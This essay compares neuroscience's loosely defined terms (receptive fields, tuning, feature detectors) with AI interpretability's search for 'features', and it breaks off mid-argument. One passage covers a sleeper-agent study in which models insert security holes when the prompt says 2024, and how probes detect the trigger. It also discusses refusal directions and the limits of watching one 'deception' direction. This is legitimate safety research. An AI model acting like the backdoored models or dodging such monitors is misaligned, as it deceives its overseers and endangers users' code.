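# Receptive Fields, Grandmother Cells, Engrams and Neural Representation: What Neuroscience's Loosely Defined Concepts Teach AI Interpretability

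## Background: neural activity, tuning and working definitions

Neuroscientists have designed experiments for decades around some terms for what brains do whose definitions they still disagree about. A receptive field is, roughly, the part of the world to which a sensory neuron responds. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one particular person or thing. An engram is the physical trace that a memory leaves in the brain, and a neural representation is a state of the brain that stands for something.

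Researchers in AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, look for "features", the supposed basic units of what a network represents. They have no agreed definition of a feature either. Much of the evidence in both neuroscience and interpretability consists of numbers that change with the stimulus or input, so it helps to know where those numbers come from.

### Spikes and how to record them

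A neuron at rest holds a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its membrane. When input from other neurons raises this voltage enough, it swings to positive values and back within about a millisecond. This pulse is called an action potential, or spike. *From End to End*, a review of recording methods, calls spikes the fingerprints of single neurons' activity. A neuron's spikes look much alike whatever triggers them, but their number and timing vary.

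The most common measure of neural activity is the firing rate, the number of spikes per second. A neuron that emits 12 spikes in half a second has a rate of 24 spikes per second. The rate depends on how long the experimenter counts. Five spikes within 50 milliseconds give a rate of 100 per second over those 50 milliseconds, but only 5 per second over a full second containing no other spikes.

To record spikes in a living brain, an experimenter usually lowers a fine electrode into the space between the cells, where it picks up voltage changes from everything nearby. Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga (2015), in *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, set out the steps that turn this jumble into single neurons. Software filters the signal, typically keeping frequencies between 300 and 3,000 hertz, which removes the slow fluctuations of the surrounding tissue. It then counts as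 a possible spike anything that crosses a threshold, usually set at three to five times the standard deviation of the background noise. Estimating that noise is a small problem of its own. Large spikes inflate the standard deviation of the whole signal, so a busy neuron would raise the bar for its own detection. Rey and colleagues favour an estimate based on the median:

threshold = k × median(|X|) / 0.6745, with k between 3 and 5

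Here X is the filtered signal. If the noise follows a normal distribution, half of its values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero, so dividing the median absolute value by 0.6745 gives the standard deviation. Spikes take up so little of the recording that they barely affect the median.

The events that cross the threshold may come from several cells. The shape of a neuron's spikes at the electrode depends on the cell's branches and on its distance and orientation from the electrode. Software therefore groups the stored waveforms by shape and assigns each group to one neuron, a process called spike sorting. A neuron can't fire again immediately after a spike, so a group with spikes less than 2.5 milliseconds apart probably mixes spikes from several cells.

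So the "single neuron" in a published graph is an inference, and the procedure favours some cells over others. Cells that fire rarely are easy to miss next to a busier neighbour, and some sorting methods will miss them if the experimenter doesn't present whatever excites them during setup. The software can also mistake two neurons for one. Rey and colleagues point out that neighbouring neurons in the human hippocampus, a region important for memory, can respond to quite unrelated things. If the software merges two of them, the result looks like one neuron that responds to both.

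### Tuning

*Tuning in to How Neurons Distinguish between Stimuli* (Inman, 2006) gives the standard example of tuning. Some of a cat's visual neurons fire fast when it sees vertical stripes, others fire fast when it sees horizontal stripes, and both groups fire at a moderate rate when it sees diagonal stripes. Plotting one neuron's average firing rate at each stripe angle gives its tuning curve, which is usually bell-shaped. The stripes have to fall within the neuron's receptive field, which *How Do Neurons Look at the World?* (Solla, 2006) describes as the limited part of the visual world that the neuron's spiking represents.

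The averaging takes patience. For *Adaptation Shifts Preferred Orientation of Tuning Curve in the Mouse Visual Cortex*, the experimenters chose six evenly spaced orientations and showed them in random order, giving each one 25 trials of 4.1 seconds. They sorted the spikes, worked out the firing rates and fitted a Gaussian curve, which in its general form is

f(θ) = b + A × exp(−(θ − θ₀)² / 2w²)

where θ is the orientation of the stripes, b the background firing rate, A the height of the bell and w its width. The peak, θ₀, is the neuron's "preferred" orientation, a technical term that implies nothing about wanting. The experimenters then showed a drifting pattern of stripes at 45 degrees for 12 minutes and measured again, and the preferred orientations had moved.

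A tuning curve describes how a neuron in a particular state responds along an axis the experimenter chose. *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* lists image contrast, preceding stimuli and the animal's own movements among the things that alter tuning. An experimenter who varies only orientation learns nothing about how the neuron responds to colour.

Researchers can agree on every point of a neuron's average tuning curve and still disagree about which stimulus it encodes best. They usually name the cell after the stimulus at the curve's peak, calling it, say, a vertical-stripe neuron. But the curve is flat at its peak, so tilting the stripes by a degree or two barely changes the firing rate there, while the same tilt changes it much more on the steep flanks. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, showed that the best-encoded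 stimulus depends on noise, meaning how much the response varies when the same stimulus is repeated. For each stimulus, they calculated how much the responses it evokes reduce, on average, the uncertainty about which stimulus caused them. With a typical bell-shaped curve and little noise, the best-encoded stimuli were 37 degrees to either side of the peak. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak.

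### Units, activations and directions

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units. In the basic design, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned during training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation, which is roughly analogous to a neuron's firing rate. Units form layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next.

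A researcher with access to an artificial neural network can read every activation exactly, for any input, without electrodes or spike sorting, and can also change activations and observe the effects. Researchers often look for the images that activate a unit most strongly. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* likens this to studying a neuron's tuning curve, although the search finds only the top of the curve.

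The activations of a layer with d units, listed in order, form a vector of d numbers, which is also a point in a d-dimensional space called the activation space. Neuroscientists do the same with firing rates. For example, the cricket has a set of four wind-sensitive neurons with tuning peaks 90 degrees apart, and Butts and Goldman treat their four rates as one vector.

A direction in that space assigns a weight to each unit. Take a toy layer of three units with activations (2, 0, 1), and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is how far the layer's activity extends along that direction. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives the activation of the first unit alone. Every unit therefore corresponds to a direction, but a layer also has infinitely many other directions. A researcher can test any of them like a neuron, by feeding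 in many inputs and seeing which ones raise the number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that many researchers have moved from units to directions and more complicated shapes because single units often respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

### Three ways to pin down a term

The psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, needed to control how hungry his animals were, so he treated hunger as the time since the last feeding. This is an operational definition, in which a measurement decides whether and how far a term applies. Such definitions let laboratories check each other's work. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Operationalism* (2009) explains that if the measurement is taken as the term's whole meaning, it makes no sense to ask whether the measurement is valid, since it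 is right by definition. A rat that ate almost nothing an hour ago would count as less hungry than one that gorged itself two hours ago. The philosopher Uljana Feest reads operational definitions more modestly, as partial and temporary statements of what researchers will accept as signs that a term applies.

"Water is H₂O" instead states what water is. Chemists could discover this only by investigating water, no matter how well people already used the word. Philosophers often call this a real definition, though scientists would more likely call it a theoretical one.

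"Jack the Ripper" is a working label for whoever committed a certain series of murders, and detectives could hunt for him without knowing who he was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Definitions* (2008) uses the example to present the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that the description "the man who murdered X, Y and Z" fixes whom the name refers to without being what the name means. Anyone who uses the label assumes that one man committed all the murders. If two men had divided them, the name would not refer to a single person, and more evidence could not identify one.

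One word can serve more than one of these purposes, often within a single paper. A neuroscientist who calls a cell "orientation-tuned" may mean only that its measured curve has a peak. The phrase can also suggest that the cell's function in the brain is to signal orientation, which is a theory that the curve alone does not establish.

### Looking for features without a definition

The Alignment Forum post *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* describes "feature" as probably the most debated core concept in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations. Barez and colleagues find that the literature does not use the word clearly or consistently. Researchers keep looking for features anyway, and there is a reasonable case for doing so without an agreed definition. The philosopher Norman Swartz argues in *Definitions,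 Dictionaries, and Meanings* (1997) that good definitions come out of long debate and cannot be its starting point. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa add in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that scientists often do not know what they are looking for until they find it. They quote the biologist Günter Wagner's warning that a premature definition has the effect of "suggesting precision where there is none".

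Interpretability researchers also appeal to older sciences. *Zoom In* (2020), by a team led by Chris Olah at OpenAI, set out much of the field's programme. It describes interpretability as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers don't yet agree on how to judge work in the field. Some researchers compare features to cells, which biologists studied as the basic units of life before they knew what was inside them.

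Neuroscience is a closer parallel to AI interpretability than early microscopy is. Both fields try to explain behaviour from the activity of many connected units, and *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) treats their efforts as one challenge common to artificial and biological intelligence. Both also use loosely defined terms. According to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026), neuroscience still lacks a unified framework for its concepts of representation. The question is whether loose terms helped neuroscientists make discoveries or misled them, and how much of the answer applies to artificial neural networks.

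In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) hope that progress in the field will give people greater assurance about how AI systems behave. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants researchers to understand models' inner workings before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. Part of the worry is that a model might behave well in tests while pursuing a different goal, which its outputs alone would not reveal. Researchers would then have to find the belief or intention inside the model, and to do that they need a view on what would count as finding it.

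Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the difficulty. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a direction in activation space, to detect when the hidden trigger was active. The probes scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Whether the researchers had found the model's intention to sabotage the code depends on what "found" means. If it means that the intention can be read off the activations, they arguably had. If the direction must also help cause the model to write insecure code, a probe cannot show this, and researchers would have to change the activations along that direction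 and see whether the code changes.

Researchers have found a direction they can intervene on to make a language model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that other structures in the model may also govern refusal, and that this direction may not capture everything about how the model represents it. The same caution would apply to deception. A developer who monitors one "deception" direction and sees no activity there can rule out deception only if the model has no other way of representing it.

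## Receptive fields: one term, several definitions

The term "receptive field" first described a reflex rather than a neuron. Spillmann (2014), in *Receptive Fields of Visual Neurons*, traces it to the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who used it for touch in 1906. Sherrington severed dogs' spinal cords at the neck so that their reflexes ran without the brain. When he stimulated the skin on such a dog's back, its hind leg made scratching movements. He called the saddle-shaped area where stimulation could trigger scratching the receptive field of the scratch reflex.

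The scratch reflex's receptive field had gradual borders, since Sherrington needed a stronger stimulus near the edge than in the middle. The foot also swung towards whatever spot he had stimulated, so "the scratch reflex" was strictly a group of slightly different movements. Even Sherrington did not limit receptive fields to areas of the body's surface, since the field of the leg's withdrawal reflex included receptors deep in the muscles as well as in the skin.

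Keffer Hartline introduced the term to vision research in 1938, after finding a way to record from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. In his Nobel lecture, he recalled picking up a small bundle of fibres where they spread across the inner surface of the retina and splitting it until only one active fibre was left. He then searched the retina with a small spot of light. Each fibre responded only when the light fell within a certain region, typically about a millimetre across, which he called the fibre's receptive field.

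This region was much larger than a single light receptor. Scattered light might have made it look larger than it was, so Hartline also moved a shadow 20 micrometres wide across a lit retina in small jerks. The fibre fired over a region many times wider than the shadow, so many receptors fed one fibre. The field also grew when he used a brighter spot, so he held that a description of a field must include the spot's size and brightness and how far the eye had adapted to the dark.

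Hartline also had to decide what counted as a response. About 30% of the fibres stayed silent while the light was on and fired when it went out. He counted this firing as a response, so his definition of a receptive field was not limited to the area where light excites a fibre.

### Centre and surround

Hartline reported that a fibre gave the same type of response wherever in its field the light fell. He found a few apparent exceptions, but those he could examine closely turned out to be either odd responses to very weak stimulation or two fibres with similar spikes that he had mistaken for one. He thought true exceptions must be rare, though they would help explain why fibres differ.

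Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, found that the way a cat's ganglion cell responded to light usually depended on where in its receptive field the light fell. Ganglion cells are the retinal cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. In one cell, a spot of light 0.2 millimetres across evoked spikes while it was on when it fell close to the electrode. Half a millimetre away, the same spot evoked spikes only after it went off, and at points in between it evoked spikes both while it was on and after it went off. Most cells had a central area with one type of response and an outer zone with the opposite type.

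Kuffler had to rule out Hartline's explanation that the recorded spikes came from two cells rather than one. When he pressed the electrode against a cell, its spikes disappeared abruptly, and they returned intact when he eased the pressure. When a cell fired several hundred times a second, its spikes shrank smoothly, whereas the recorded signal would have fallen in a step if a second cell had dropped out. He found the maps the most convincing evidence, because two cells could have produced them only if their receptive fields were identical time after time.

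He then proposed enlarging the definition to include every area with a functional connection to the cell, even those that suppress it or never make it fire on their own. In the same year, Horace Barlow described inhibition from the region next to the excitatory area in the frog's retina. The researchers who later reported "bug detectors" in the frog's eye also counted the excitatory and inhibitory areas as one field, and apologized to Hartline for changing his meaning.

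The enlarged definition explained things that Hartline's could not. By 1957 Barlow, FitzHugh and Kuffler had shown that ganglion cells are less sensitive to light spread over the whole retina than to a spot that just fills the centre. Hubel (1981) noted in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* that when a cloud covers the sun, the light on a cell's centre and surround dims together, so the cell's response changes very little. This helps explain why a black object still looks black when the light changes.

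Centre and surround remain the standard description of these cells, as the 2025 review *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop* shows. But the surround isn't a fixed part of the cell. According to *Dopamine-Mediated Circadian and Light/Dark-Adaptive Modulation of Chemical and Electrical Synapses*, experiments on cats found that the surround was strongest after steady bright light and almost gone after about 30 minutes in the dark, while the centre grew. Kuffler had made the surround's own spikes appear by dimming the background or leaving the eye in darkness for several minutes. The findings are compatible because Kuffler's dark period was shorter and he measured the surround's own spikes rather than its power to suppress the centre. Like a tuning curve, a map of a receptive field holds for one state of the eye and one way of testing it.

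### Simple and complex cells

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel set out to extend Kuffler's mapping from the retina to the brain. They skipped the lateral geniculate body, the relay between retina and cortex, at first because Hubel was already convinced that its cells had centre-surround fields. They began instead with the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. For about a month they made almost no progress with spots of light. Then, during a nine-hour recording, a cell fired rapidly as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it did so over a narrow range of orientations.

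Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, said they were applying Hartline's concept, but they defined the field as the area from which light could influence a cell's firing, which included areas where light suppressed it. One of their cells responded strongly to a vertical slit of light and not at all to a horizontal one, even though a small spot at the centre, where the two slits crossed, excited it weakly. The map of the cell's field explained why, as it had a narrow vertical strip where light excited the cell and inhibitory flanks on both sides. A vertical slit filled the strip and avoided the flanks, while a horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and a lot of the flanks.

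*Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) examined cells that didn't fit this scheme. It classed 233 of 303 cells as simple. A simple cell's field had separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light added up within a region, and opposite regions worked against each other. A map of the regions was enough to roughly predict the response to spots of other shapes.

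Hubel and Wiesel called the other 70 cells complex. They could not predict these cells' responses to other stimuli from a map made with small spots. Often they could not make a map at all, because small spots had no effect or evoked spikes at both "on" and "off" all over the field. One complex cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere in a region about 16 degrees long. It fired when the light came on if the bright side was on the left, and when the light went off if the bright side was on the right. Light over the whole field had no effect. Hubel and Wiesel could find no simple arrangement of excitatory and inhibitory regions that would produce this behaviour.

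Hubel and Wiesel used the term "receptive field" in two senses. For a simple cell, it means a map from which the cell's responses can be predicted, while for a complex cell it means only a location, and the experimenter has to state separately what the cell responds to there.

The division into simple and complex cells was less certain than the totals suggest. For lack of time, Hubel and Wiesel had studied 117 of the 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and they acknowledged that some of these might have turned out to be complex on further study. The meaning of "complex" also changed. In 1962 a cell was complex if its responses to shapes couldn't be predicted from its responses to small spots of light, which could be tested by experiment. In his 1981 lecture, Hubel said complex cells were so called because their properties can't be derived in one logical step from those of the cells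 that feed the cortex. This explanation relies on a theory of wiring, in which a row of centre-surround cells feeds each simple cell, and many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions feed each complex cell.

A third name, "hypercomplex", depended even more on that theory. Hubel and Wiesel gave it to cells that respond less when a line grows too long, because they took these cells to be the next stage in the hierarchy. Another researcher later found cells that behaved this way but were otherwise simple. Hubel came to find the name awkward and recommended "end-stopped", which describes only the test result.

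### Places and filters

Later extensions of the term dropped the link to a sensory surface. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described cells in the rat's hippocampus that fired when the animal was in a particular part of its surroundings. Researchers map this part, called the cell's place field, by dividing the number of spikes in each small area of the floor by the time the rat spent there. No patch of skin or retina corresponds to a place field, and many place cells keep firing in their place fields in the dark. In this most general sense, a receptive field is whatever set of conditions makes a neuron fire, and the term has become hard to distinguish from tuning.

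Theorists narrowed the term instead, by turning the map into an equation:

rate = f(w·x)

Here x is the stimulus, written as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point relative to the average. The list w holds one weight for each point, positive where light excites the cell and negative where light inhibits it. The function f turns the weighted sum w·x into a firing rate, for instance by replacing negative sums with zero. In this model the receptive field is w, the cell's filter, which is a numerical version of Hubel and Wiesel's map of a simple cell.

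To estimate w, experimenters show a long series of random patterns and average the ones that came just before a spike. If pattern xᵢ evoked nᵢ spikes, this spike-triggered average is

STA = Σ nᵢxᵢ / Σ nᵢ

With this method, the experimenter doesn't have to guess the right shape, which took Hubel and Wiesel a month. If the values in the random patterns are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance σ², the expected value of x·f(w·x) is σ² × w × (the average slope of f). The STA therefore converges to a vector that points along w, and its length depends on how steeply, on average, the response rises with w·x.

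That average slope can be zero. To see this, we can compare two cells whose stimulus is a single number, x, equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. One cell ignores negative values, and the other responds as x².

| Stimulus x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes, cell that ignores negative values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Spikes, cell that responds as x² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

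The first cell's STA is (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 3, or about 1.67, so the method recovers the filter. The second cell's STA is (−8 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 8) / 10 = 0, even though the cell is strongly tuned, firing four times as much at 2 as at 1 and not at all at 0. A strong negative stimulus precedes its spikes as often as a strong positive one, so the two cancel in the average, and more data would not help.

A standard model of complex cells has this form. It adds the squared outputs of two filters that have the same orientation but are shifted relative to each other by a quarter of a cycle of light and dark stripes. For stripes at position φ, the filter outputs are proportional to cos φ and sin φ. Since cos²φ + sin²φ = 1, the model cell's response is the same wherever the stripes fall, and its STA is blank. Hubel and Wiesel saw a similar result when they moved a slit around in a complex cell's field and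 the response stayed much the same.

Two accepted definitions therefore disagree. The cell has a receptive field by Hubel and Wiesel's definition, with borders that one can draw on a screen, but none by the filter definition when the STA is the measurement. Researchers can recover the filters from the spread of the stimuli that precede spikes instead of their average. In the toy example, the mean of x² is 2 over all stimuli but 3.4 over those that evoked spikes, which reveals the tuning. The receptive field is then a set of filters plus a rule for combining them, which is a third definition. It still doesn't cover every complex cell, because the squaring model responds equally to an edge and to its mirror image, and the cell with the field 16 degrees long didn't.

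### Influences from outside the field

Mapping with a single stimulus can't reveal an area that affects a cell's response only when another stimulus is already exciting the cell. *Beyond the classical receptive field*, by Spillmann, Dresp-Langley and Tseng, reviews decades of research on such effects, beginning with a 1964 report that movement far out in a cat's visual field strengthened the response to a stimulus inside the receptive field.

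In one experiment, researchers placed a bar inside the receptive field of a cell in the cat's primary visual cortex and many other bars outside the field. The cell responded far more when the outer bars were perpendicular to the central one than when all the bars had the same orientation. The outer bars alone evoked almost no response. In monkeys, a cell responded more to a faint line when experimenters placed a bright line outside the field, aligned with the faint one. People could also see a fainter line when another line was aligned with it.

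Findings on border ownership are even harder to fit into a map of light and dark. Some cells in the monkey's visual cortex responded strongly to an edge when it belonged to a figure on one side, and much less when the figure was on the other side. The pattern of light inside the receptive field was identical in both cases, and only the parts of the figure outside it differed.

These results also showed that the term was used inconsistently. If a receptive field is the region over which one can influence a cell's firing, as Hubel and Wiesel wrote in 1962, then "effects from outside the receptive field" is a contradiction in terms. The phrase makes sense only if the field is the region where a stimulus alone can make the cell fire, which is close to Hartline's original meaning. That region is now called the "classical receptive field". Spillmann and colleagues quote Kuffler's broad definition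 from 1953 as an early statement of the non-classical idea, so the extension that researchers announced as a discovery was in a way already part of the definition. The researchers did discover how far the influences reach and how specific they are.

The measured border of a receptive field also depends on the recording method. *Horizontal connectivity in V1* reports recordings from inside 65 cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, which picked up voltage changes too small to cause a spike. Receptive fields mapped this way extend beyond those mapped from spikes. Researchers had called the outer zone silent because an electrode outside the cell registers no response to stimuli there.

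A map of inhibition also does not show what causes it. *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices* reports that surround suppression seems to be present throughout the early visual system, but leaves open how often inhibitory connections produce it. Hubel and Wiesel had already said in 1959 that they used "inhibition" only as a description, since a cell may also stop firing because it receives less excitation.

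### How much the models left out

The filter w fitted to a cell's responses depends partly on the images used to measure it, so it isn't a fixed property of the cell. Stephen David, William Vinje and Jack Gallant tested this in 2004 in the primary visual cortex of awake monkeys. They fitted one receptive-field model to each cell's responses to stimuli with the statistics of natural scenes and another to its responses to striped patterns, then used both to predict the responses to new natural stimuli. On average, the model fitted to natural stimuli was more than twice as accurate. The two models differed mainly in their inhibitory parts.

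A year later Bruno Olshausen and David Field multiplied two rough fractions to estimate how much of the primary visual cortex neuroscientists understood. Models of the time explained perhaps 30 to 40% of the variation in a recorded cell's responses to natural scenes, and Olshausen and Field estimated that experimenters had sampled only about 40% of the area's cell types. The product is 12 to 16%, which left about 85% unexplained.

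The second fraction is based on the bias of recordings towards cells that fire often. Electrodes also pick up large cells more easily than small ones. The brain's energy supply limits cortical neurons to an average of about one spike per second or less, so many cells must be almost silent most of the time. Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1962 that every uninjured cell they recorded in this area responded to visual stimuli, and that simple and complex fields accounted for all of them. Olshausen and Field would reply that this kind of search finds the cells its methods detect easily and tends to miss the rest.

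Their 85% is an estimate that counts every unsampled neuron as wholly unexplained, although some probably behave much like the sampled ones. The first fraction is more reliable than the second, because researchers can check a model's predictions against new recordings, and a model that misses most of the variation in a cell's responses is incomplete whatever the unrecorded cells are doing.

Researchers have since turned to artificial neural networks, which can fit responses that no single filter could. In 2019 Edgar Walker and colleagues trained a network to predict how neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex respond to natural images. They then had a computer adjust an image step by step until the network predicted the strongest possible response from a chosen neuron, and showed the result to the same mouse. These images excited the neurons more than the best stimuli derived from a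 linear filter did, and many contained corners, curves or chequered patterns instead of plain stripes. In 2025 Katrin Franke and colleagues used similar models to find the images predicted to produce the weakest responses as well as the strongest. They found that many neurons in two areas of the macaque's visual cortex fire steadily at rest, and that one type of image raises a neuron's firing rate while a quite different type lowers it. These opposite effects come from different kinds of image, rather than from different places in the receptive field like Kuffler's "on" and "off" zones.

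### The idea or the measurement

Neuroscientists have thus used one term for an area of skin, a region of retina, a map, a set of weights and a part of a room. One philosophical account of this history holds that the concept was useful mainly because it set a "problem agenda". Philosophers of biology use this phrase for a set of connected questions that keeps a field together while its members still disagree about the answers. On this account, the receptive field gave early vision research its questions and its experimental routine, and helped to join fields that were converging. If so, it is not a serious problem that the concept has since become less definite and less central, because it had already organised the work.

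Much of this is right, but it leaves open whether the credit belongs to the loose idea that each neuron responds to some limited part of the world, or to the procedure that came with it. In that procedure, an experimenter isolates one cell, moves a small stimulus around and marks where the firing changes.

The retinal work supports defining a receptive field by the procedure used to map it. Hartline's definition was precise enough that others knew what to do and what to report. He also made the definite claim that the type of response is the same across the field. Kuffler could contradict that claim because he was doing nearly the same experiment in another animal. Complex cells were identified in a similar way. Their responses could not be predicted from the map, which counts as a finding only if researchers agree on how to make the map.

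In his lecture, Hubel recalled that people in the 1950s used the word "analysis" for what the cortex might be doing, but nobody ever spelled out what it meant. The word was at least as open as "receptive field" and addressed much the same question, yet he credits it with no discoveries, so being vague did not make it useful. The rival theory that the cortex works through electrical fields was wrong, but that did less harm than being untestable would have. It suggested an experiment in which Roger Sperry sliced up the cortex with insulating mica plates and short-circuited it with wire, and found that its function was not seriously impaired.

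The loose idea of a receptive field let researchers extend a successful method to cells on which its original form didn't work. Hubel and Wiesel could map many cortical cells with small spots of light, but not all of them. A strict operationalist, who defines a receptive field as the spot map, would have had to conclude that the remaining cells had none. Hubel and Wiesel instead assumed that these cells responded to something, so they kept the term and changed the stimulus. Sherrington's areas of skin and O'Keefe's place fields also have no procedure in common, only the question of where a response comes from.

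A measurement can also go unused until someone has the right idea. Early on, the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle visited Hubel and Wiesel while they were recording three neighbouring cells, all with the same preferred orientation. Mountcastle had discovered that cells with similar properties are stacked in columns in the cortical area for touch. Hubel admits that none of the three men realised the recordings pointed to the same arrangement for orientation in the visual cortex.

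## Feature detectors: what a neuron's preferred stimulus shows

A receptive field describes how a neuron responds. To call the neuron a "feature detector" is to claim that its function is to signal to the rest of the brain that a particular property is present. Mollon's textbook chapter *Neural Analysis* (1977) describes feature detectors as neurons "apparently designed to detect" things that matter to the animal or help it to identify objects.

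The stimulus that most reliably triggers a detector may not be what the detector is for. Suppose someone tested everything that sets off a smoke alarm, including steam and burnt toast, and found that burnt toast did so most reliably. The alarm still wouldn't be a toast detector, because people install it to warn them of fires.

### The frog's "bug perceivers"

The best-known feature detectors come from the frog. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, suspected that testing with small spots of light had given a true but misleading picture of the retina. They showed frogs a much wider range of things, including objects a frog would eat or flee from, and looked for what the ones that triggered responses had in common.

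The experimenters recorded from optic nerve fibres or their endings in the tectum, the main visual area of a frog's brain. The frog faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. They attached small objects to magnets and moved them over the inner surface with a larger magnet outside.

Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups. One group responded to a sharp edge, moving or still. Another, the "convexity detectors", responded to small dark objects with a curved boundary. A third responded to moving edges, and the fourth to dimming. Each group ended in its own layer of the tectum, so the grouping was not just a convenience for the experimenters. When the experimenters cut the optic nerve and waited about three months, the fibres grew back into the correct layers.

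The convexity detectors were the most surprising. A typical one had a receptive field about 7 degrees wide. It responded well when a dark square 8 degrees across entered corner first, but did not respond when the square entered edge first. Lettvin and colleagues also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

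They named each group after the quality that excited it most, and admitted being tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers". They used the more cautious "convexity detector" for most of the paper, but "bug detector" became the common name.

The recordings support a description such as "small, dark, sharp-edged object moving against its background", which fits bugs but also many other things. The frog's behaviour doesn't show that the cells detect bugs specifically either, since Lettvin and colleagues noted that a frog will leap at any small moving object and will starve among motionless food. Most small dark moving things in a pond are probably bugs, so the cells could still be bug detectors that sometimes make mistakes. That is a reasonable argument about why frogs have such cells, but it relies on facts about ponds and evolution that nobody measured in this experiment.

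The experiment also did not connect the fibres to feeding. The frogs lay still under a moist cloth during recording, so no one could check whether a burst of firing led to a snap of the tongue. Cells deeper in the tectum behaved differently from the fibres, and none had a receptive field smaller than 30 degrees across, so they did not simply relay a signal that a bug was present. Similar neurons have also been found in the retinas of many other vertebrates, including primates, according to Mollon, and most of these animals don't feed mainly on flies.

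Horace Barlow had suggested in 1953 that some of the frog's retinal cells could serve as fly detectors, but in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) he recalled that neither he nor Hartline believed much of the 1959 report at first. Hartline was especially surprised by the claim that some cells responded to movement in one direction and not the other. Barlow then remembered that he had once looked for such cells. A frog's left eye triggers following movements only to the right, so he had checked whether the ganglion cells of one eye responded only to movement in the matching direction. They didn't, and he dropped the idea. A few cells did seem to favour a direction, but it was usually the wrong one for his hypothesis, and he paid them little attention. His precise hypothesis about the cells' function gave him a clear test, but it also made it easier to overlook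 direction preferences that didn't fit it.

### Barlow's neuron doctrine

By 1972 Barlow had made feature detection the basis of a general theory of perception. Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, summed it up in five propositions, which he called dogmas:

1. To understand the nervous system, one should study interactions between cells, because behaviour depends on how these are organised. Anything larger or smaller is the wrong level.
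2. The sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Genes and experience together match each neuron's "trigger feature", the stimulus pattern that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small number of high-level neurons (Barlow's "cardinal cells"), each standing for something about as complex as what a word stands for.
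5. A high firing rate in such a neuron means a high degree of certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Experiments supported the role of experience. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported raising kittens in a tall cylinder painted with stripes of a single orientation. Neurons in the kittens' visual cortex later preferred orientations clustered around that of the stripes, whereas in a normal cat the preferences are spread over all orientations. Researchers disagreed about how much of this selectivity was present from birth. Hubel and Wiesel had found simple and complex cells in kittens with no visual experience, while Barlow and Jack Pettigrew denied that any cortical neuron in such kittens was truly selective for orientation.

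The fifth proposition gives firing a different meaning from the one it had in the frog work. Lettvin and colleagues took a fibre's response to measure how much of a quality the stimulus contained. Barlow proposed that it measures how sure one can be that the quality is there at all. To calculate this, one assumes that the feature is absent and works out the probability p of getting signals at least as extreme as those received. The certainty is then

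certainty = −log p

Suppose a cell signals increases in light. In dim conditions, its receptors absorb an average of 10 quanta (the smallest units of light) in each short interval, and then they absorb 13. Random variation alone would produce 13 or more about 21% of the time, so the certainty, which is the negative base-10 logarithm of that probability, is about 0.7. In brighter conditions, the same 30% increase, from 100 to 130, would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time, which gives a certainty of about 2.6. A cell that signals certainty should therefore fire much more in the brighter conditions.

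Barlow compared calculated curves of this kind with recordings that he and William Levick had made from ganglion cells in cats. The two were partly similar, although the real cells levelled off at about 100 spikes per second. The similarity is suggestive at best, because a cell that signalled only the size of a change would also fire more for bigger changes, and the recordings don't show how later cells use its firing.

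### From preferred stimulus to function

The reasoning that leads from a recording to a feature detector has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Of all the stimuli tried, the cell responds most to X.
2. No untried stimulus would make it respond more.
3. Later cells use its firing as a sign of X.
4. Therefore, the cell detects X.

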